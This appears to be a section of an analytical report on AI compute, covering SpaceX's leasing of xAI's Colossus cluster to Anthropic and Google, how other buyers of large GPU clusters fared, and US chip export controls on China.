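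Google has similar freedom, since either side can end its contract with 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. If SpaceX missed the delivery deadline of 30 September, Google could cancel after a month's grace or accept fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee, according to Asianet Newsable. The New York Times puts Google's payments at about $800 million a month. The reason this differs from the contract's fee is unclear, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). A late delivery would explain it, but that is a guess. At the contract's rate, $800 million would pay for about 96,000 GPUs.

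A Google spokesperson described its contract as temporary "bridge capacity" for a business product, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*. The article adds that Google owned about 5% of SpaceX, so it stood to gain from a contract that made SpaceX more attractive to investors a week before the share sale.

The exit clause caused some confusion. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes SpaceX's original filing of 20 May, in which either party could end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice. On 28 May, Musk called the deal "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", as quoted in capefearadvisors' newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, which is critical of the filing. The June amendment then added an initial three-month period. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk's description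 matches the amendment if his 180 days included the notice period. Read literally, his words describe a lease three months longer.

Musk also said that SpaceX had asked for the short term, in case it needed the chips back.

### Why rent to competitors?

SpaceX tells investors that the leases are part of a "dual monetization strategy", in which it uses some compute for its own models and earns money from the rest, while keeping the right to take leased capacity back. It says it has enough compute for both.

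The New York Times account of 23 November is harder to reconcile with that. In August Musk temporarily renamed a group chat with hundreds of engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* reports that he threatened to dismiss anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was failing to compete, and demanded that selected engineers explain each week what they were using chips for. He also told staff that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores. The chat's new name may have been partly a joke or a way to pressure staff, and the change came three months after the first lease. But Musk also showed employees data in which the company was trailing, and Nicolls's remarks in November are consistent with that.

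Part of what xAI gained was spare capacity. It used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025, according to internal documents described by the Times, though "used" is ambiguous. If it refers to utilisation, meaning the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed, less than half is normal for a large training run. If it means that more than half of the chips were idle, xAI had bought far more than it could use. The second reading fits better with what happened next, since a company can rent out idle chips but not the unused speed of busy ones.

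Mixed hardware may have made Colossus less useful for training. If a GB200 and an H100 get the same amount of work at each step of a training run, the GB200 finishes in about 40% of the time the H100 needs, then sits idle until the H100 is done. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but that makes the software more complicated, and a slow network adds more idle time. Mixed hardware is less of a problem for serving users, because a small group of identical chips can answer each request. Anthropic seems to have wanted the capacity mainly for this. When it announced the lease, it said the chips would improve its paid Claude plans, and it doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding tool. The same cluster could therefore have been worth more to Anthropic than to xAI, although nobody outside xAI knows how much time Colossus lost to mismatched chips.

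Weak demand for Grok left chips free to rent out. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Times that renting out compute earns SpaceX substantially more than Grok does.

xAI also lost many of the people who knew how to use the chips. Half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026, before the first lease. The later cuts are weaker evidence, because they came after SpaceX had turned to renting. It ended a project to build AI companions in September and broke up the 60-person team behind its image and video generator in November. It also moved engineers from another project to Grok's core abilities, so it hadn't given up on competing.

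The purchase of Cursor suggests SpaceX thought it lacked data from programmers and enough reach among developers, neither of which chips alone had provided. SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for the company, nearly five times what its AI segment spent on equipment in 2025. In its filing, SpaceX stresses the data that programmers generate when they use Cursor, which it expects to help train Grok, and the chance to put its models in front of more developers.

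Price is probably the strongest explanation for why xAI rented out its GPUs. Google's monthly rent is more than the AI segment's revenue, including X, for the whole first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's initial rate of about $5.30 per GPU-hour was well above the market price of an H100, which was just under $2 in January. At those prices, each experiment on Grok had a visible cost in lost rent, which helps explain Musk's sudden interest in revenue per GPU.

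Spare capacity also can't explain the later contracts, because the first lease would have used much of it. If SpaceX charged Anthropic the same rate per chip throughout, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 800,000 GPUs. At Google's rate, it would pay for about 370,000. With Google's chips added, the two customers would have between 480,000 and 910,000 GPUs, while Musk has put the company's total at more than a million. The range is too wide to tell how much is left for Grok, but SpaceX is now buying chips to rent them out.

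SpaceX had another reason to sign when it did, because it was about to sell shares to investors. Reuters noted in May that the first lease gave the company a major customer just before the sale.

### What money and speed bought

A newcomer with enough money can reach the frontier quickly. Before Colossus, xAI was one of many companies with a chatbot. A year after the cluster started, Grok 4 scored among the best models in the world on independent tests. Musk's money and reputation also contributed by helping him hire experienced researchers, but xAI couldn't have trained models of that size without the chips.

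Keeping the lead was harder for xAI than taking it, and Grok 4's lead lasted a month. Building a cluster in 122 days instead of two years saves a newcomer about 20 months, but only once, and the leaders can then build large clusters too.

SpaceX tells investors that the quality of AI depends directly on compute. xAI's decline is consistent with compute being very important, though staff, data and customers may be important too. xAI had some of the largest single clusters but less total compute than the companies it was chasing. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI ended 2025 with only about half as much compute as Anthropic and a third as much as OpenAI. If xAI also used less than half of what it had, the gap in usable compute was even wider.

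The cluster turned out to be a good investment, though this had little to do with Grok. Chips keep their value even if the owner's models fail, as long as somebody else wants them, and rents happened to rise in 2026. Whether the investment stays good depends on a few customers. Musk said at a conference in November that Anthropic was highly likely to keep renting and wanted much more, IBTimes UK reports. But according to a note from a meeting with analysts, which circulated online that month and was reported by Infobae, Anthropic would leave by mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this, and Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice. If rents fell, Anthropic could leave or demand a lower price just when SpaceX would find it hardest to replace the income.

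xAI's history alone can't show what another buyer should expect. Nobody knows how Grok would have done with the same chips and different managers, or with the same researchers and rented chips. Few newcomers have a social network to supply data and users, or an owner who can merge them with a profitable satellite business when they lose $6 billion in a year. A buyer that made all the same decisions could have gone bankrupt if its chips had come online when rental prices were falling.

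## How did other companies and states that bought large clusters fare?

Meta bought far more chips than xAI and took longer to train a frontier model on them. In 2023, Inflection AI planned what it called the largest AI cluster in the world, and nine months later most of its staff had left for Microsoft. Newer developers such as Reflection have mostly rented GPUs. Governments, including those of Abu Dhabi and India, have bought or subsidised GPUs, hoping to build their own AI industries.

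### Meta's slow route to the frontier

In March 2024, Meta announced that it aimed to have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year (Meta, 2024). Together with its other chips, these would give it computing power equivalent to nearly 600,000 H100s. Meta was already one of Nvidia's largest customers. The research firm Omdia counted about 150,000 Nvidia GPUs among Meta's earlier purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*.

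Meta used some of these chips to train Llama, its family of open-weight models. The largest model in the Llama 3 generation took 30.84 million GPU-hours, which 350,000 H100s could supply in less than four days. If experiments took nine times as much compute as the final run, the fleet could have done both in about five weeks. The rest of the company also needed the chips, but a shortage of hardware is unlikely to have held Llama back.

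Llama 3.1 405B came close to the best closed models on Meta's own tests in July 2024. Its successor, Llama 4, disappointed people when it was released in April 2025. According to Fortune (2026), critics accused Meta of training the model on test questions, which a Meta executive denied. The Llama family as a whole got a middling reception from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

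Meta responded by spending on people. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta then went on what Fortune (2026) describes as a recruitment spree. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, delivered soup by hand to researchers he wanted to hire and promised the new division "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI. So the chips may have helped Meta indirectly, by attracting people who knew how to use them.

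The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, after spending nine months rebuilding Meta's training methods. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that the new methods can match Llama 4 Maverick's capability with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta got this figure by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results and comparing the compute each method would need to reach a given level.

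If the claim of a tenfold saving in compute is right, better methods did more for Meta than the growth of its fleet. The fleet grew roughly fourfold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, assuming Meta met its target and Epoch AI's later estimate of 2.3 million H100-equivalents is about right. But the saving is less impressive by industry standards, because most estimates have the compute needed for a given capability falling between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, and Llama 4 was a year old. Meta may just have caught up with what other developers had learned in that time.

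Meta also used other developers' open models in training Muse Spark, including Alibaba's Qwen and models from OpenAI and Google, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Capital Brief. An unnamed Meta executive told Bloomberg that the model wasn't yet as capable as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in every area. Meta admitted to gaps in coding and long tasks, and an updated version in July still trailed the leaders on a coding leaderboard.

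Muse Wonder, which followed in October, was much stronger. Meta trained it at Prometheus, its new gigawatt-scale data centre. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that the larger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (both 53). The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* adds that it tied with Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5. Muse Wonder Full led on one test of long coding projects but trailed both Opus 5.5 and Astra on a test of command-line work. Only subscribers to Meta's coding tool can use it, and the version developers can build on scored 52.

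Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", a fair description that implies Meta's earlier models were not at the frontier. Meta took two and a half years from its 350,000-GPU announcement to produce one. It spent $72 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expects to spend $135–145 billion in 2026 (Meta, 2026), though not all of that is for AI.

### Why Meta could afford to be wrong

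Meta avoided the trouble most companies would face after spending this much on chips and releasing a disappointing model, because it had another use for the chips. The recommendation systems behind Instagram and Facebook run on the same GPUs and took up about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025, according to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI.

Better recommendations keep people in the apps longer and make ads more effective. Meta told investors in October 2026 that its AI work had raised clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases after a click, by 15.7%, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. Meta's quarterly revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, to $64.6 billion. It showed 10% more ads at 14% higher prices, which accounts for nearly all of the increase.

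Not all of that growth comes from GPUs. Meta also had 3% more daily users, and advertisers change their budgets for many reasons. But even a modest share of the growth would be worth billions of dollars a quarter. xAI had to find tenants for its spare chips, and they can leave on 90 days' notice. Meta doesn't face that risk with the chips it uses for its own recommendation systems.

In the third quarter, Meta spent $34.9 billion on capital projects, more than the $32.8 billion its operations brought in. It had $82.5 billion in cash and securities, so it can afford a small shortfall for years, but it can't afford to double its spending every year. Its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%, though a legal settlement caused about three-quarters of the drop. Investors have been worried about the spending for some time. Meta's shares fell 7.7% in after-hours trading in October 2025, when the company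 warned that costs would rise much faster in 2026 (The Independent, *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026*, 2025).

Meta's advertising business probably can't absorb several times as many chips, either. Better targeting must bring in less and less extra revenue at some point, and nobody outside Meta knows how close that point is. For now, though, Meta is short of computing capacity. It rents more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Its new Muse agent had 10 million users in the United States and Canada, and Zuckerberg said the agent's computing needs would delay its launch elsewhere.

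### Inflection: a cluster without a business

Inflection AI, co-founded by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, made Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. In the summer of 2023, the company announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and several wealthy individuals, bringing its total to $1.525 billion. It also announced that it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s with Nvidia and CoreWeave. According to VentureBeat, the company believed this would be the largest AI cluster in the world, ahead of Meta's 16,000-GPU cluster. Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn* reported that Suleyman said most of the new money would go towards the cluster.

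Renting 22,000 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour, a low price for 2023, costs about $385 million a year. All the money Inflection had ever raised would have paid for four years of this, with nothing left for salaries, and its chatbot, Pi, brought in little revenue.

Inflection's models were respectable. The company said its first model beat most of those then available. It trained the second on 5,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the planned cluster. In March 2024 it claimed that an update, Inflection-2.5, came close to GPT-4. Later that month Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, which reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection turned to selling AI software to businesses.

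Inflection had no product that could pay for its next cluster, which would have had to be several times larger. Its technology doesn't seem to have been the problem, since the company had come close to matching GPT-4 a year after that model appeared, with only a few dozen staff. Microsoft was already Inflection's investor and cloud provider, and OpenAI's main backer, so it was well placed to take over the team. Microsoft AI, the division Suleyman joined to run, has since trained MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter model, without distilling from other companies' models.

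### Reflection: renting instead of building

Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection in 2024 to make open-weight models in the United States. Investors put in $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $8 billion, before the company had released an open-weight model, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*.

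Reflection rents compute rather than owning a large cluster. In June 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month until the end of 2029 for GB300s and other equipment at Colossus II, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). In July it signed a contract worth more than $1 billion with Nebius, according to CNA. The SpaceX contract would come to $6.3 billion over its full term, about three times what investors had put into Reflection the year before. But either side can leave with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Reflection had committed to only about $900 million of that. The same clause allows SpaceX to take the chips back if a larger customer wants them.

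Reflection released the weights of its first model, Beam, on 16 October. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusually detailed about the hardware, and makes it possible to see what a well-funded newcomer gets from its GPUs. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token, and Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

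which is almost exactly the figure for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek did its pre-training in 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800s. Reflection used 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours, although each of its chips has more than twice the peak speed.

Part of the difference is that DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster than the 16-bit ones Reflection mainly used. Another part is the time Reflection lost to 103 interruptions, about one every five hours. Restarting training typically took ten minutes, and getting nearly back to full speed took another 50. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had recovered. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into work that Reflection kept, though it used the cluster for something else during part of the remaining time. Utilisation averaged 18% while the run was going.

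Reflection's engineers learned from this. Before the last fifth of the run, they relaunched it with a batch of fixes, including better detection of faulty hardware, and the productive share rose to 92.3%. That kind of experience doesn't come with GPUs bought from Nvidia. Reflection also kept 8 of the 72 GPUs in every cabinet as spares, so a run on 6,144 GPUs needed cabinets containing 6,912.

Reflection then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s, which took some 7.1 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as pre-training. By comparison, all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 0.2% of its total GPU-hours. At $7 to $11.50 per GPU-hour, roughly the range of 2026 prices for these chips, Reflection's two stages together would cost $72–118 million. Reflection hasn't published what it paid.

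Reflection needed more than GPUs. It started with 245 billion web pages from outside providers and a public archive, and filtered and deduplicated all its data down to 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. The standard filters for web text would have thrown away 80–88% of its technical pages, so it wrote its own. For reinforcement learning, it needed nearly a million practice environments and ran the sandboxes for them on more than 20 separate clusters of ordinary computers.

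Reflection's Beam is good but not at the frontier. On a test of command-line work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6, Kimi K3 88.3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 81.0 and Beam 80.1, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). On a software engineering test, Beam trailed the DeepSeek model by 29.8 points. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released one day before Beam with 816 billion parameters, doesn't match the top Chinese models on the command-line test either, according to Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026).

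Reflection sells Beam mainly on efficiency, claiming that it matches GLM-5.2 on hard reasoning with a third to a quarter of the inference compute. That estimate multiplies the active parameters by the number of tokens the model writes. It leaves out reading prompts and running the servers, so a customer's savings could be quite different. Beam's scores were still rising when the reinforcement learning ended, and Reflection is training a larger model. It had also held talks to raise $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models*. Beam suggests that a year of heavy spending can put a company in the second rank of open model developers.

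### Mistral and Thinking Machines

Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, has moved from renting GPUs to buying its own. It trained the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s and released it in December 2025. The model ranked sixth among open-weight models in LMArena's user votes, a good result for a cluster of that size. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 GB300s, and it has since moved on to Large 4.

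Mistral is less exposed than Inflection was, because it sells to European companies and governments that want a supplier outside the United States and China. Some of them care more about where the chips are than about a few points on a benchmark. Mistral also rents out computing capacity, so its data centre can stay in use even if demand for its models is weak. But it still has to repay the loan if rental prices fall.

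Thinking Machines Lab went furthest in prioritizing people over chips. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in 2025 and raised $2 billion at the start, largely on her team's reputation. Its first product, Tinker, helps customers adapt open-weight models made by others. The company rents computing from Google Cloud. It trained and served models there twice as fast on GB300s as on the previous generation of chips, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, though Nvidia has an interest in promoting its own products. Like Inflection, the company lost some of the people whose reputations had helped it raise money to larger competitors. Two co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and another had already gone to Meta.

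### Whose chips are in the Gulf?

The United Arab Emirates had a large language model before it had a large cluster. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B. It trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon's cloud. The training compute works out at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 over a year later. Falcon 180B was among the best open models of its time and performed somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

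The UAE then began planning for far more hardware. In May 2025, G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The site is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which could hold about 2.4 million GB200s if all the power went to computing equipment.

These are plans, and far fewer chips have been allowed into the country. In November 2025 the United States, which controls exports of these chips, authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about 1.5% of what the full campus could hold. Other companies hold their own licences. Microsoft said the same month that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates, or about 6,800 H100s, and had permission for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. It uses the chips it has there to offer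 customers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own.

Even the delivered chips mostly do the same work they would do in Virginia. The Emirates gets investment, construction, faster service for local users and perhaps some influence with the companies involved. It doesn't gain the ability to train a frontier model, which depends on who decides what the chips do and whether local researchers know how to use them. Local developers' models have become smaller while construction plans have grown. The largest of the Falcon models released in May 2025 had 34 billion parameters, and K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released that September, was built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

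Saudi Arabia has followed a similar path with Humain, an AI company that its sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Humain has talked of up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, some of them in the United States. In November 2025 it received authorisation for 35,000 GB300s, the same number as G42 and about 6% of that figure. xAI is one of the main tenants it has announced, for a 500-megawatt site. Humain's own model, ALLaM, specialises in Arabic and has 34 billion parameters, so it needs far fewer than 600,000 chips.

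Both countries have also invested directly in the leading developers. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, a stake due to become shares in SpaceX, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, took part in OpenAI's funding round in November. Investing this way may well be a better way to profit from frontier AI than training a model, but it gives neither country a model it could keep running if relations with Washington broke down.

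In March 2026, the American government brokered a deal under which Reflection will help South Korea develop its own AI systems. Korea could keep running an open-weight model on its own machines if the supplier left, but it would still need people who can train the next one.

### Public computers in Europe and India

The European Union's programme builds on scientific supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU comparable to an H100. It could pre-train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro in roughly two weeks if it ran nothing else. But climate scientists, physicists and many others share the machine, so a developer gets a set number of hours on it.

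Tilde, a small Latvian company, won 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI, an EU supercomputer in Finland with older AMD chips. It used them to train a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages that commercial models handle badly. That's a good use of public hardware, and it was free for Tilde. But developers can't compete with OpenAI this way, because the allocation ends and they have to apply again to run the experiments for their next model.

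The European Commission wants to go further, and in February 2025 it proposed raising €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five of these with GB200s would together have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025, and many users would share them. As with the Gulf campuses, these figures are for chips that are planned but not yet running.

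India subsidises GPU rental through the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024. Private cloud companies supply the GPUs and the state pays part of the price, so approved users can rent them for less than a dollar an hour each. The programme had signed up about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025. The government avoids building data centres or guessing which chips will last, but it has to decide who should get the subsidy.

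India's largest early award went to Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, which was to get 4,096 H100s for six months. That would be about 18 million GPU-hours, more than six times what DeepSeek needed for V3's final run. In February 2026, Sarvam released two models that it had trained from scratch with a focus on Indian languages, the larger with 105 billion parameters. Both are well behind the frontier, but India now has a team that has done large-scale training, which it would not have got by renting land to a foreign cloud company.

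### What varied besides compute

Falcon 180B (2023), DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and Beam (2026) each used between 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, so comparing them is a rough natural experiment. V3 was far better than Falcon, and Beam is far better than V3. Most of that improvement must come from better methods and data, and from reinforcement learning, which the pre-training figure excludes. A state or company that considers only how many chips to buy is therefore ignoring most of what determines how good its model will be.

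Talent seems to matter most for whether a buyer gets a good model at all. Meta had the chips in 2024 but got its frontier model after it replaced its people and methods. Its fleet was also growing over the same period, though, and Muse Wonder came out of a new gigawatt data centre, so Meta may have needed both the new people and methods and the extra compute. The role of data is harder to judge from outside, but Meta bought a stake in Scale AI and Reflection has a million practice environments, which suggests that neither company thought text from the web was enough.

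Whether a buyer survives a bad model depends more on its revenue and other uses for the chips than on how good the model was. Inflection's models were better relative to their rivals than Llama 4 was, yet Inflection was the company that lost its team. A buyer with an advertising business, customers renting its chips or a government behind it can try again. Government backing also makes states patient buyers, perhaps too patient, since nobody forces them to notice when a cluster is producing little.

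The evidence comes from a handful of cases and is likely to miss failures, because buyers who fail quietly don't publish technical reports. In the table, "announced" means that a purchase is planned, and "authorised" means that the buyer has permission to import the chips. Neither means that the chips are running.

| Buyer | Chips and date | Models | Standing at release | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
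| Meta | 350,000 H100s planned for 2024; 2.3 million H100-equivalents owned by end of 2025 | Llama 3 and 4, Muse Spark, Muse Wonder | Llama 4 and Muse Spark behind the leaders; Muse Wonder Full close to the top | At or near the frontier, with a profitable advertising business |
| Inflection | 22,000 H100s announced in 2023; 5,000 used for Inflection-2 | Inflection-1, 2 and 2.5 | Near GPT-4 by its own tests | Sells business software; founders and most staff left in 2024 |
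| Reflection | About 10,500 GB300s used for Beam in 2026, on rented capacity | Beam | Level with GLM-5.2, behind the best Chinese open models | Training a larger model |
| Mistral | 3,000 H200s for Large 3; 13,800 GB300s financed in 2026 | Large 3, Large 4 | Large 3 sixth among open models on LMArena | Behind the frontier, with European customers and its own data centre |
| Thinking Machines | GB300s rented from Google Cloud | Tinker, a tool for adapting open models | Not comparable | Has lost several co-founders to larger rivals |
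| United Arab Emirates | Five-gigawatt campus announced; 35,000 GB300s authorised for G42 in 2025 | Falcon, K2 Think | Falcon 180B among the best open models of 2023 | Host to foreign developers and investor in OpenAI |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000 chips announced; 35,000 GB300s authorised in 2025 | ALLaM | Specialised in Arabic | Host to foreign developers and investor in SpaceX |
| European Union | About 24,000 GH200s in JUPITER since 2025; gigafactories announced | Small models for European languages | Useful for neglected languages | Shared public machines, no frontier model from them |
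| India | About 38,000 subsidised GPUs by late 2025 | Sarvam's 30B and 105B | Behind the frontier, focused on Indian languages | A local team with training experience, no frontier model |

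## How far have Chinese developers got under US chip export controls?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Chinese developers release models only months behind the American leaders. Some observers conclude that the controls failed. Others think the controls work slowly, and that they limit a company's ability to run experiments and serve users more than its ability to train one good model. Judging between these views requires knowing which chips Chinese companies could get and when, because they trained some of their best-known models on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them.

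### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. The H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, stayed under the connection limit, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

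BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the limit on connection speed and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP ≈ peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The main limit was 4,800, so the H800 was far over it. The rule also required licences for sales to more countries, including the Gulf states, which is why G42 and Humain needed American permission for their chips.

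Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's peak speed but slightly faster memory. That made it poor for training but fairly good for inference. In December 2024, BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory. A summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

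The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 in the Biden administration's last days, would have extended licensing to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could have bought almost none. Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India, would each have had a default limit of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the three years to the end of 2027, though companies that met security conditions could have bought more. The 35,000 GB300s that G42 later received permission to buy are equivalent to roughly 90,000 H100s, well above the default limit for the whole UAE.

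Industry and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS didn't formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026.

In April 2025 the US administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the H20, so allowing sales again brought few chips into the country.

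In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse export licence applications for such chips, but since January 2026 it has considered each one individually. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity that goes to American customers for domestic use, and mustn't reduce the manufacturing capacity available for American customers. Buyers have to follow compliance procedures, and an independent tester in the United States has to check the chips. The US government also charges a 25% tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China.

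### Why so few H200s arrived

According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026), the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each by May 2026, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. Buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Chinese officials reportedly worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities after passing through the United States, and wanted companies to buy domestic chips. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

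The first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H200) to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval.

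The Hong Kong figure may be too high. If Nvidia's quarterly sales included all 600,000 chips, they would have cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of such a chip, so either most of them are missing from that quarter's revenue or the count is too high. If the count is right, Beijing is keeping out more computing power than China may have produced domestically in several years.

### The rental route

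A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them in another country. The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips anywhere if they were "for" a company headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly cover selling that company time on somebody else's chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity as a service wasn't subject to its rules. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres serving Chinese customers.

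Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s or 300 GB200s. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and data centres that repurpose chips they already have.

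At the pace of DeepSeek-V3's training, 760 H100s would take about 14 months to pre-train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So the limit rules out competitive training runs but allows some inference and small experiments. The limit also exempts commercial recommender systems, which should help ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

BIS says that renting out chips in this way has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and BIS's own previous advice makes them hard to accept. The government also seems to have been divided over the rule. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between departments.

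In December 2026, American rules still bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successors, the Rubin chips. Companies can apply to sell the H200, but Nvidia isn't shipping it. Sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so the details may change. Trump and Xi Jinping had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen in November, but China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures if the two governments can't resolve the dispute, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

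### How much compute does China have?

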